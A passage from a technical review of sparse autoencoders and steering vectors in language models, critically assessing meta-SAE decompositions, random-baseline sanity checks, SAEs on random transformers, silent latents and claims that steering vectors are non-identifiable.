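| Continent (Asia or Europe) | 2.4 | −1.3 | 1.2 |
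| Currency (yen or euro) | 3.8 | −0.9 | −1.8 |

Replacing the whole latent changed all four facts. For the last column, the team removed three of Tokyo's meta-latents (for cities, names starting with T, and Japan) and added one of Paris's, for features of Romance languages. The model then preferred French and the euro but still placed Tokyo in Japan and Asia. The ordinary latents couldn't change the language and currency separately from the country and continent.

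This is better evidence than the geometry alone, because it shows that directions found by the meta-SAE can have partly separate effects on the model's output. But the separation wasn't clean, since Japan was about 330 times as likely as France in the model's output before the edit and less than three times as likely afterwards. This may be partly because the edit rebuilt the latent from its meta-latents and so lost whatever the meta-SAE had failed to reconstruct.

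The team found the successful edits by trying every combination (up to 512) of the two cities' meta-latents, and some sets of facts could not be changed. Some edits made sense, such as moving Tokyo to Europe with a meta-latent for French cities and regions, but a meta-latent labelled for the letters "-us" could move Tokyo to France. The team admitted that their explanation for this was unsatisfactory. With three cities in one small model, it is hard to tell how often the labels would predict an edit's effect. An experimenter could test this by choosing the edits beforehand for many more cities and comparing their effects with those of random directions of the same length.

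### Would an ideal dictionary also decompose?

When the team first published their results, a commenter objected that a small, somewhat lossy meta-SAE might work even on an ideal dictionary, if it could ignore rare features or properties with little loss. They added that one could do the same with a smaller SAE and claim that the larger SAE's latents were merely compositions of the smaller one's. A member of the team replied that an ideal SAE would have no structure relating its features, so there would be nothing for a meta-SAE to recover. The team member agreed with the point about the smaller SAE, and saw their contribution as showing that such decompositions are possible, whatever the method.

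The reply is right if an ideal dictionary has unrelated directions. If all 49,152 directions were random, four meta-latents picked from 2,304 random ones would explain only about 5% of the variance. Training would raise this, but by a rough estimate to no more than 20%. The actual figure is 55%, so the decoder directions share a lot of structure.

But atomic features may be related. In Bricken and colleagues' conjecture, for instance, the true features often form clusters. If a dictionary had 2,304 unrelated clusters of about 21 atomic features each, and any two features in a cluster had a cosine similarity of 0.53, a meta-SAE could explain about 55% of the variance by assigning one meta-latent to the centre of each cluster. The percentage therefore can't show whether latents are combinations of other units or atomic units that resemble each other.

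The right-hand column of the Einstein table shows the same problem. The Einstein latent's direction is more similar to the Edison latent's than to any latent's in the 3,072-latent SAE, but Edison is not a part of Einstein. The two latents are similar because both men are famous scientists. "Famous scientist" might be a component that the network adds to its representation of each man, or it might only be our name for what the two representations have in common. Days of the week raise the same question. Bussmann and Leask found that a weekday latent in their smallest SAE pointed close to the average direction of the individual day latents in a much wider one. Any group of similar directions has an average like this, so its existence doesn't show that the network uses "weekday" as a component of "Monday".

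*Tree SAE* (2026) relies on the same inference when it measures composition. It finds each latent's highest cosine similarity to any other latent, averages these values, and treats a high average as a sign of composition. A dictionary of distinct but closely related features would also have a high average.

There is some evidence that part of the similarity between latents comes from the training loss, and not just from related concepts. Bussmann and colleagues found that decoder directions were less similar in Matryoshka SAEs than in ordinary SAEs, which they took as a sign of less composition. On artificial data with a known hierarchy of features, their ordinary SAE learned similar directions for general features and the specific features beneath them, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the true directions with little overlap. The extra similarity in that test therefore came from the loss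 and not from the features. The similarity that remains between latents in a language model's Matryoshka SAE could come from related concepts, or from combinations that this training doesn't prevent.

### The half that is left over

The meta-latents leave almost 45% of the variance in the decoder directions unexplained. If the Einstein latent's six meta-latent directions were perpendicular unit vectors, their strengths would account for only about 37% of the squared length of its decoder direction. The team acknowledged that Einstein is more than the sum of his meta-latents, and that the remainder might be unique to him or itself divisible.

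If decomposing the Einstein latent leaves a remainder unique to Einstein, the network might have an atomic feature for him, and the SAE might have attached "German" and "scientist" to it because they always occur with him. The latent would then be a mixture, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the network represents Einstein only by his attributes.

More meta-latents would reduce the remainder but make the decomposition less informative. With 49,152 meta-latents, the meta-SAE could use one for each decoder direction and reconstruct them all perfectly. The Einstein latent, for example, would then decompose into a single Einstein meta-latent. The team recognised this limit, which matches the one Dorrell derived for very wide dictionaries. The size of the parts therefore depends on the width of the meta-SAE, and the method provides no way to choose the right width. The team said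 they wouldn't be surprised if meta-latents were no more atomic than the latents of an ordinary SAE of the same width.

Another commenter pointed out that a meta-SAE also has a different bias from an ordinary SAE, because it counts every decoder direction equally, however often the latent is active in text. Rare concepts therefore have more influence on the parts it finds, and a concept that the original SAE has split into many latents is counted many times.

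Even a perfect decomposition of the directions would not show whether GPT-2 uses the parts. The team compared two philosophical theories of how concepts relate. In one, a complex concept contains simpler ones as parts. In the other, concepts are connected by inference, so that thinking of Einstein leads one to think of Germany. A network could work in the second way if it had a single unit for Einstein and later layers retrieved his nationality. Einstein's decoder direction might still resemble those of other Germans because they lead to some of the same outputs.

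### Training against decomposition

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, used the method during training. He trained an SAE with 20,480 latents on GPT-2 Large together with a meta-SAE, and penalised the main SAE for decoder directions that the meta-SAE could easily reconstruct. If e is the reconstruction error for one direction, its penalty is

exp(−‖e‖²/s²)

where s sets how quickly the penalty falls as the error grows. A direction that the meta-SAE reconstructs perfectly gets the maximum penalty of 1.

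The gains were modest. The average absolute correlation between latents' on-off patterns fell by 7.5%. On a test of how well a description predicts where a latent is active, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248. Only 51.6% of latents scored higher than their counterparts in the ordinary SAE. Replacing the activations with the reconstruction raised the language model's loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the ordinary SAE. Early results on Gemma 2 9B also looked positive, but those SAEs hadn't finished training.

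Levinson's examples are mostly words with several meanings. An ordinary latent was active on "too" in both "too hot" and "me too", and the new SAE had a separate latent for each use. In Gemma, a latent for "cookies" split into one for baking and one for web browsing. These splits are useful, but they make latents more monosemantic rather than more atomic. The Einstein latent was already active for one coherent concept, and the question was whether the network builds that concept from others. Levinson himself says that representing Einstein may be a good use of a latent.

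The strongest penalty he tried worsened both the correlations between latents and the reconstruction. He suggests that it forced directions apart even when their similarity reflected something real in the data. This supports the objection that easily decomposed directions are not necessarily a fault.

### Which conclusions hold up

The experiments give strong evidence that the smaller SAEs are incomplete. Most of the "novel" latents passed a direct test, and wider SAEs preserved more of the model's predictions. The evidence is weaker for SAEs in general. Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no SAEs with millions of latents, so they can't rule out that a much wider dictionary, or one trained with a different loss, would include every feature the network uses. They also haven't shown that such a dictionary exists, and even the widest SAE they trained on GPT-2 left some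 of the activations and some of the model's performance unexplained.

The experiments give good reason to reject the assumption that a latent in a wide SAE is indivisible just because it has a clear label. Many decoder directions share components, and some of those components have their own effects on the output. Together with the "short" latent in Gemma, this makes it likely that at least some latents combine things the network can use separately. We don't know how many do, since neither the 55% nor the 73% measures this. The experiments also don't settle whether GPT-2 represents Einstein by combining "German", "scientist" and the rest, or has a feature for him that happens to point in a similar direction.

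## Do SAEs recover known features and beat random directions?

We can't directly check whether GPT-2 has a feature for Einstein, so experiments on the Einstein latent are hard to interpret. When researchers build artificial activations from features they choose, they can check whether an SAE finds those features. With a real network, they have to rely on indirect scores, such as how accurately an SAE reconstructs the activations or how easily someone can describe its latents. A high score is evidence of success only if an SAE that had missed the features would score lower. One way to test this is to randomize part of the SAE or part of the network.

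### Three thousand known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used both artificial data and random baselines. For the artificial data they drew 3,200 random directions fᵢ in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation as

x = b₁c₁f₁ + b₂c₂f₂ + … + b₃₂₀₀c₃₂₀₀f₃₂₀₀

Here bᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it isn't, and cᵢ is its strength. About 20 features were present at a time. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, both matching the data. For each feature, the team found the decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity and checked whether that similarity exceeded 0.8. This cutoff is demanding, since the closest of 3,200 random directions would typically reach only about 0.34.

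In the more realistic version, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9%. So an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them.

The percentages give every feature equal weight, whether it is present in one activation in 16 or one in 300,000. The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features. Given the frequencies the team used, the most common 8% of features would account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% for about 99%. TopK's result is therefore much better than it sounds. It also fits Peng and colleagues' recovery principle that SAEs find the most prevalent features first.

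In the other version of the test, all features were equally common, so rarity can't explain the failures. Three of the designs recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK found 3 of 3,200) while explaining at least 67% of the variance. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

### Why TopK succeeded

TopK's success shows that the activations contained enough information to identify the features, and that an ordinary SAE could find them. The other three SAEs must therefore have failed because of how they were designed or trained. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active latents leaves less room for training to find alternative solutions. BatchTopK, by contrast, can use more latents on one activation and fewer on another. The data may also have suited TopK, because the number of features present stayed fairly close to 20, and this number may vary more in text.

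Features also interfered with one another unusually strongly in this test. Each absent feature overlaps slightly with the 20 that are present, which by a rough calculation produces a false signal nearly half as strong as a real feature. With 3,180 absent features, an encoder that simply projects the activation onto each direction will give dozens of them readings as strong as a present feature's. By the same estimate, 160 present features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B would produce a false signal only about a quarter as strong as a real feature. The failures may therefore overstate how badly these designs do on real activations. However, the artificial features were also independent of one another, which should have made them easier to separate.

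On real activations, a TopK SAE did not clearly beat Korznikov and colleagues' random baselines. They conclude that TopK's advantage on the simplified data is an artefact of that data, but this doesn't follow. They also argue that the scores used on real activations can't establish whether an SAE has found the features. If so, those scores can't establish that TopK failed to find them either.

Their own follow-up also points the other way. It used more realistic artificial activations, with correlated and hierarchical features, from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 to 0.44 for the other three. With 100, it was 0.83 for TopK and at most 0.50 for the others.

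Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested SAEs on the same data with a more elaborate encoder, based on a search method called matching pursuit. These SAEs improved their reconstruction by exploiting the overlaps between features, without learning the features themselves.

Success on artificial data is limited evidence about real networks, because people build that data on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions. A method that recovers those directions perfectly could still give misleading results on a network that stores some concepts as curves.

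### SAEs with random parts

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three handicapped versions:

- The *frozen decoder* has random decoder directions that never change. Only the encoder and the offsets learn.
- The *frozen encoder* has random encoder rows. The activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- The *soft-frozen decoder* starts with random directions, and each may move during training as long as its cosine similarity to its starting point stays at 0.8 or above.

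They reasoned that if the usual scores reflect learned features, fully trained SAEs should easily beat all three baselines. In the abstract, they report that the baselines "match fully-trained SAEs" in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The baseline scores for interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the one for probing comes from the frozen decoder. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds.

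| | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In the interpretability test, a language model described each of 200 latents from the text that activated it most. A second model then used the description to predict which of 100 passages would activate the latent. Half of them did, so guessing would score 0.5. The frozen encoder did much worse on this test than the soft-frozen decoder, with only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scoring above 0.7.

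For probing, the team found the single latent that best separated texts with a given property, such as a language or an author's profession, from texts without it, and trained a classifier on that latent. Guessing would again score 0.5. They point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some latent will correlate with almost any given concept by chance.

Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines. The frozen-decoder baseline had a trained encoder, so its probing score of 0.69 doesn't show that random latents detect concepts as well as trained ones. The frozen-encoder baseline is a better test of that, and it scored 0.64. This is still well above guessing, so a probing score of 0.64 would not be evidence that an SAE's encoder had learned anything.

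The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is also too small to mean much. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored one published SAE five times on this probing test and estimated that a difference below 0.035 between two single scores could be noise. A newer version of the test, with 113 datasets instead of five, was much more precise. Chanin also found that two other scores in the same widely used suite got worse at some settings as an SAE trained for longer.

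Korznikov and colleagues compared the full SAE with each baseline across two models, three layers and two SAE designs. The full SAE's lead was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With three seeds per SAE, a real difference could easily miss significance, so it is too strong to say that the baselines "match" the full SAE. But many of the gaps are smaller than one would expect between learned features and random directions.

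### What the editing score measures

The causal-editing test, which uses the RAVEL benchmark, is the most relevant to steering. For example, to change the country that the model associates with Paris, an experimenter replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and decodes the result. The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. A trained mask chooses which latents to replace, so the test measures what a well-chosen group of latents can do, which a single latent may not be able to do alone. The score averages *cause* (how often the target fact changes) and *isolation* (how often the other facts don't).

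An edit that did nothing would score 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, which average to 0.5. The fully trained SAE scored 0.22 above that baseline, while the SAE with a frozen decoder scored only 0.05 above it. Using truly random decoder directions therefore removed about three-quarters of the benefit.

On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, every SAE, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. One Llama baseline explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485. The edits barely worked with any SAE in these settings, so the close scores are weak evidence about whether random directions are as good as learned ones.

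### How much a soft-frozen decoder can learn

The soft-frozen decoder did match the full SAE at editing, but its directions are only partly random. Each can be written as

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random starting direction and u is any direction perpendicular to it, both of length 1. Training can choose u freely. In 2,304 dimensions, a random r is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so a latent can reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with that feature. The closest of 73,728 purely random directions would reach only about 0.09.

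Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen latent has a less than 10⁻³¹⁵ chance of being able to reach a cosine similarity of 0.8 with a given feature. They conclude that soft-frozen latents must do well without finding meaningful directions. But the calculation doesn't rule out a weaker match that is still useful. In Gemma, the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, and the model still used that latent to spell the word.

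They also tried stricter limits. The second column below is the largest similarity a latent could reach with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction.

| Minimum similarity to start | Learnable part | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.562 |

The differences among the top three rows are about as large as the variation between seeds, while the drop in the last row is much larger. So editing seems to need directions that are at least slightly trained, but not much more than that. The soft-frozen decoder's good score suggests that an SAE can score well with directions far from any feature, but it is poor evidence that random directions are enough.

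The baseline is somewhat realistic, because ordinary SAEs also begin with random directions. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80 (it ended at 0.86), while most of its decoder directions had barely moved. The team suspects that ordinary training gets most of its reconstruction from small adjustments to a random dictionary.

Retraining with a different seed can test this. If two SAEs with different seeds both kept a similarity of 0.8 to their starting directions, their matching latents could have a similarity of at most about 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, even if they had learned the same u. But Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of latents in two Pythia SAEs agreed at 0.7 or more, and other teams found higher shares. Those latents must have moved much further from their random starts. Some of the latents that did not reappear may never have moved far, which would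 fit Ghosh and colleagues' finding that latents take much longer to settle than reconstruction does.

Korznikov and colleagues use their results to criticize how researchers evaluate SAEs, and don't claim that SAEs learn nothing. The evidence roughly supports this position. Anyone who cites a score as proof that an SAE has learned features should first show that the SAE clearly beats the baselines on that score.

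### SAEs on random transformers

The frozen baselines randomise part of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead trained normal SAEs on networks with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and randomised the weights in several ways. One method replaced every weight with noise of the same average size as the original. Another kept the *embeddings*, the vectors that represent each token as it enters the network, and randomised everything else.

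Like Korznikov and colleagues, they scored each latent by how well a language model's description of it predicted when it was active. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped across layers, but in the smallest model the random networks scored noticeably lower. Reconstruction was often similar for trained and random networks.

One control used the trained network but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared. The descriptions then scored little better than chance, even though the later layers kept their learned weights. The scores therefore depended much more on each token having a consistent vector than on anything the later layers had learned.

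A short calculation shows how a random layer can pass on structure it never learned. If its input is a sparse sum, x = Dz, and the layer multiplies by a random matrix W, the output is

Wx = (WD)z.

The code z is unchanged and only the directions are new, so an SAE could still find a latent for the word "file". Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but Heap and colleagues found signs in toy experiments that small random networks preserve such structure and may even make their inputs look sparser.

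Several researchers replied that the scoring was at fault. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one of them noted that single-token latents are the easiest to describe automatically, and that all three example latents from random networks were of this kind. Another participant endorsed the view of Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on TopK SAEs, that the evaluation method was to blame. Gao was willing to bet that latents from random networks are much worse. The thread also includes a reference to the random-weights control that Bricken and colleagues ran in 2023.

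Data from Heap and colleagues support this reply. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained networks, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random networks. They explicitly leave open the possibility that SAEs find more in a trained network than in a random one.

The dispute is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests. Both sides accept that the average description score can't be used to distinguish learned features from the structure of the text, and that other measures can. One such measure is the share of latents that reappear across seeds, which fell sharply when Gerasimov and colleagues randomised GPT-2's weights. But a convincing label is weak evidence that a particular latent reflects something the network learned, especially if the label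 amounts to a single word.

### Latents that steer but never activate

Shi and colleagues' toy example of latents that match a feature but never activate for it comes from Bal (2026), a single-author preprint titled *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. Bal's tiny network compressed 32 features into eight dimensions, keeping only the 22 most important. He trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents and matched each of the 22 features to the closest decoder direction. He then tested whether the matched latent was active when only that feature was present, and what happened when he ablated the latent or steered with it.

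In the better SAE, with four active latents, the two silent latents had cosine similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998 with their features.

The explanation is how the network stored those features. When two features rarely occur together, a network can save space by giving them opposite directions. Suppose it stores "hot" along (1, 0) and "cold" along (−1, 0), and an SAE has a latent whose encoder row and decoder direction are both (1, 0). For "hot" at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0) and the latent's value is 2. For "cold" at strength 2, the activation is (−2, 0). The encoder computes −2, and the ReLU sets the latent's value to 0.

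Bal ignored the sign of the cosine similarity when matching, so this latent would count as a perfect match for both features. Its value is already zero on a "cold" input, so it can't detect "cold", and ablating it there does nothing. But subtracting twice its decoder direction from (0, 0) gives (−2, 0), which is exactly how the network represents "cold".

The toy network behaved this way. One latent was active on every input with feature 1, and ablating it moved that feature's output 535 times as much as the average of the others. The same latent was also the best match for feature 8, but ablating it had no effect on feature 8's output. Steering with the latent's direction reversed moved that output 310 times as much as the others. Bal found five such cases across two SAEs, with steering ratios from 143 to 310 and ablation effects of exactly zero.

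A latent that steers well can therefore be useless as a monitor. The ablation result depends on the formula, though. Lin and colleagues' formula removes the activation's whole component along the direction, so it would turn (−2, 0) into (0, 0) and remove "cold".

The matching rule partly caused this problem because it ignores sign. A latent's value can't be negative, so a latent whose decoder direction points opposite to a feature shouldn't count as a match. With 128 latents for 22 features, another latent may have pointed towards feature 8 and responded to it, with a slightly lower similarity. Matching with the sign included would have found such a latent. Bal argues that better training can't remove the problem, because a more accurate direction makes the reversed match look even closer. That is true when matching ignores sign, but an SAE with a latent for each side of the axis would represent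 both features.

His most striking number needs correcting. The abstract says that up to 77% of features with a match of at least 0.90 in a degraded SAE had latents that never activated, and Shi and colleagues repeat this figure as 17 out of 22. But in his more detailed account, he identifies only one of the 17 as reaching 0.90, with a similarity of 0.92. When he retrained the same setup with stricter control over randomness, 18 features reached 0.90, and three of their latents never activated. On a different operating system, the result was four out of 19. All of these results come from one toy network, and the later ones use one seed per SAE, so the mechanism is more convincing than the rates.

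Bal also ran the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts such as astronomy and beekeeping. No one knows the true directions in this model, so he estimated each from eight prompts about the concept and eight that were not about it. Only seven concepts had a match above a lowered threshold of 0.5, and one of those seven latents never activated. A single latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. That latent might represent a direction that many topics share, or the estimates might have shared errors, a real risk with so few prompts.

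## Why successful steering does not show that a latent is atomic or unique

Suppose that a latent is active on the right inputs, the SAE that learned it clearly beats random baselines, and adding its decoder direction reliably makes the model produce what the label describes. The latent could still combine several features that the network uses separately, and other directions could have the same effect.

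### One direction or several

Suppose that a decoder direction d is exactly a weighted sum of three other directions:

d = u₁m₁ + u₂m₂ + u₃m₃

Steering with d at strength α then gives

x + αd = x + αu₁m₁ + αu₂m₂ + αu₃m₃.

Adding the one direction on the left side gives the same vector as adding the three on the right. The later layers receive only this vector, so every output probability is identical, on every prompt and at every strength. This holds even if the later layers are nonlinear, because the same input still gives the same output.

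In the toy SAE, d₃ = 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂. Adding 5d₃ to the activation (1, 0) gives (4, 4), and so does adding 3d₁ + 4d₂. If the rest of the network multiplies the two coordinates, a nonlinear operation, the output rises from 0 to 16 either way.

In any network, adding d is the same intervention as adding all its parts together, but the parts' separate effects add up to the effect of d only if the later layers are linear. Adding only 3d₁ gives (4, 0) and leaves the output at 0, while adding only 4d₂ gives (1, 4) and raises it to 4. These effects add up to 4, but adding both parts together raises the output to 16.

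The latent for the compound concept "blue square" has direction (b + s)/√2, so adding it at strength √2 adds one unit of "blue" and one of "square". Steering succeeds both in a network that processes colour and shape separately and in one that looks up each combination in a table, so success can't show which kind of network it is.

The direction of the Golden Gate Bridge latent could be the sum of directions for suspension bridges, San Francisco and famous landmarks. Clamping the latent would then add all three, and Claude would still describe itself as the bridge. Nobody has shown that the latent is such a sum, but the steering result can't rule it out.

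Ablation doesn't help either, since ablating a compound latent removes its parts together, in the same proportions.

If a sum only approximates d, adding the sum is a different intervention from adding d. The meta-latents that Leask and colleagues found for GPT-2 left almost half of the variance in the decoder directions unexplained, so adding a latent's meta-latents is not the same as adding its direction. If the unexplained remainder is counted as one more part, the sum equals d exactly.

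### Any direction can be a sum

It would be just as wrong to conclude that a latent is compound because its direction equals a sum. For any vector m,

d = m + (d − m).

The Golden Gate Bridge direction can be written as the sum of the broccoli direction and the remainder after subtracting broccoli from the bridge. Adding both parts to Claude's activations would make it talk about the bridge, but this would not show that the network represents the bridge using the broccoli direction.

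Less silly decompositions have the same problem. Let p be the "blue square" direction, (b + s)/√2, and let q be (b − s)/√2, which we could call "blue rather than square". Then

b = (p + q)/√2.

"Blue square" is a sum of "blue" and "square", but "blue" is also a sum of "blue square" and "blue rather than square". The arithmetic gives no reason to treat either pair as more fundamental.

A researcher can make decomposition harder by allowing only a few parts, all from a fixed dictionary and with positive weights. A short decomposition is then more surprising, but it may only reflect a resemblance, like the one between Einstein and Edison. To call a latent compound, we need evidence that later layers respond to the parts separately. Neither the decomposition nor successful steering provides that evidence.

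### The null-space argument

Atomicity concerns different descriptions of the same vector. Uniqueness fails in another way, when different vectors have the same effect.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this is always possible. They consider how a small change to an activation affects the logits, the scores from which the model calculates the probability of each next token. If o(x) stands for the logits at activation x, then for a small enough strength α,

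o(x + αv) ≈ o(x) + αJ(x)v.

J(x) is the *Jacobian*, a matrix that lists how strongly each logit responds to each entry of the activation. Its *null space* is the set of vectors v₀ for which J(x)v₀ = 0. Adding such a vector to the steering vector does not change the steering effect on the logits in this approximation. For example, if the logits depend only on the first two entries of a three-entry activation, then steering with (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 7) has the same effect, although their cosine similarity is only about 0.30.

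The argument works only if the null space contains more than the zero vector. Models usually have more logits than activation entries, so such a null space need not exist. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on the *effective* rank, which ignores directions whose effect is less than about 1% of the strongest direction's. But a large enough step in a direction with a weak but nonzero effect can still change the output.

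Even where the argument works, the shortest vector with a given effect is still unique. All the vectors with the same effect as (2, 1, 0) share its first two entries and differ only in the third, which has no effect, so (2, 1, 0) is the shortest. In general, under the linear approximation, every vector with a given effect on a given prompt is the shortest such vector plus a component that doesn't change the logits. Someone who believes in canonical features could accept this kind of ambiguity.

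### Five traits in two models

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, using the traits formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they took 50 pairs of prompts that differed in the trait and calculated v, the average difference between the paired prompts' activations at the model's middle layer. They then added a random unit vector v⊥, perpendicular to v, and compared the text the model generated when steered with v to the text it generated when steered with v + v⊥.

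Automatic classifiers scored how strongly each text showed the trait. Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, averaged about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Venkatesh and Kurapath treat anything below 0.2 as negligible and conclude that the two vectors are equivalent.

The test depends on the length of v. The paper fixes the length of v⊥ at 1 but uses v, the difference between average activations, without rescaling it or reporting its length. If v had length 1, the combined vector would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with v, and the test would be meaningful. If v had length 10, the similarity would be 0.995, and the test would compare v with almost the same vector. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports activation lengths of about 75 and 188 at two late layers of a model with 2 billion parameters, though differences between averages are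 usually much shorter.

A separate test used perpendicular vectors as long as v and measured the logits directly. A vector in the null space wouldn't change the logits, but adding the perpendicular vector moved them 54% to 105% as far as steering with v had. In Qwen, the figure was at least 85% for every trait. Random perpendicular directions are therefore not in the null space.

Venkatesh and Kurapath interpret this test differently. They compare adding v⊥ to v with replacing v by a random vector of the same length, and find that adding v⊥ changes the logits only 0.47 to 0.73 times as much. But in thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost perpendicular to v, so it is practically the same kind of vector as v⊥. Replacing v changes the logits more because it also removes v, so the activation changes by a vector about √2 times as long as v. If every direction affected the logits equally,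 the ratio would therefore be 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is within Qwen's range of 0.67 to 0.73.

Llama's ratios are lower because v moved its logits more than a random direction did. For formality, v moved them by 119 and the perpendicular vector moved them by 64. If unrelated directions shift the logits at right angles to each other, replacing v with the perpendicular vector should change them by about √(119² + 64²) = 135. The measured change was 137. We would expect this result if removing v undoes its effect and random directions have sizeable effects of their own.

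Venkatesh and Kurapath also suggest that a perpendicular vector may change the logits without consistently strengthening or weakening the trait. This is plausible and would explain the classifier scores. But it differs from the null-space argument, which requires the outputs to stay the same. It also doesn't provide a real alternative to v, because v + v⊥ contains all of v.

Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of the null space by counting the directions in which activations on 200 prompts hardly vary. This leaves only about 60 of Llama's 4,096 directions outside the null space. (They report null-space shares of 86% to 94% for the two models, but their formula gives 93% to 99%.) However, 200 activations can vary in at most 199 directions, so this method would count most of the space as null in any network of this size. Changing activations along a direction in which they hardly vary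 on these prompts could also have a large effect. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether their estimate matches the null space of the Jacobian.

Their proof also uses one null space for all prompts, although the Jacobian depends on the prompt. If one prompt's logits don't depend on the third entry of an activation and another's don't depend on the second, each prompt has a null space, but no nonzero vector lies in both. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that 57 directions matter in Llama. If these were different for every prompt, 72 prompts could cover all 4,096 dimensions. They argue that different prompts depend on the same few directions, but they never measured the Jacobians to check.

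Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a stricter definition that avoids both the approximation and this problem. If ψ stands for the rest of the network, a vector v belongs to the *behavioural null space* for a set of activations X only if

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X.

A vector that meets this condition can't be detected from the network's output on X, but it is much harder to show that one exists.

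In another experiment, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared v with the direction in which the same activations varied most. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores differed little, with Cohen's d at most about 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions and still gave similar scores. But Venkatesh and Kurapath did not compare either vector's scores with those of unsteered text. The scores would also have been similar if neither vector had changed the sentiment, which seems the likelier explanation when the vectors are so different.

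Finally, they tested v and v + v⊥ on new topics and genres. For truthfulness and agreeableness, Cohen's d was about 0.7 even on prompts like the original ones, far above their limit of 0.2. They attribute these large values to more variable classifier scores, but greater variation would normally make Cohen's d smaller. The paper shows how steering vectors could be non-unique, but its experiments don't establish that they are.

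### Perpendicular vectors that steer alike

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) provides better evidence. It compared several ways to make a model's written reasoning reflect what actually influenced its answer. In three models, vectors found by optimisation were almost perpendicular to those calculated from average differences (absolute cosine similarity at most 0.04), but had comparable effects on behaviour. Even two versions of the average-difference method produced similar vectors only in the largest model, where their cosine similarity was 0.80, compared with 0.26 and −0.01 in the other two.

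Vectors at different layers can also have similar effects. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a separate vector at each layer of Qwen2.5-Math 7B to improve its reasoning, and most of them performed about equally well. By the last layer, the changes they caused had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 with one another. The exception was the vector added at the last layer itself, whose similarity to the others was about 0.21, which suggests that it works differently. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained vectors for all layers at once to imitate the effect of a prompt. Different training methods produced quite different vectors, even at layers where the resulting activations closely matched the prompted ones.

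A single direction can also steer a model at more than one layer. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) took a latent's decoder direction from layer 28 of Gemma 2 9B and added it at earlier layers, where its effect was about as strong. Successful steering at a layer therefore does not show that the network computes the concept there.

These results make it hard to argue that a direction must be the network's own just because it steers well. But they don't show that the network has several separate features for the same concept. Suppose the output depends only on the first entry of a two-entry activation. Adding either (1, 1) or (1, −1) raises that entry by 1, so the two vectors have the same effect even though they are perpendicular. The network has one relevant direction here, (1, 0), and both vectors have a component along it.

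This explanation can account for only a limited number of vectors. At most 1/c² mutually perpendicular vectors can each have a cosine similarity of at least c to the relevant direction, which allows 11 at a similarity of 0.3. A larger set would have to include vectors with lower similarity, and these would need to be longer to have the same effect. Comparing vectors at equal length can therefore help distinguish a direction that the network reads from one that merely overlaps with it.

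### Too strong for the natural range

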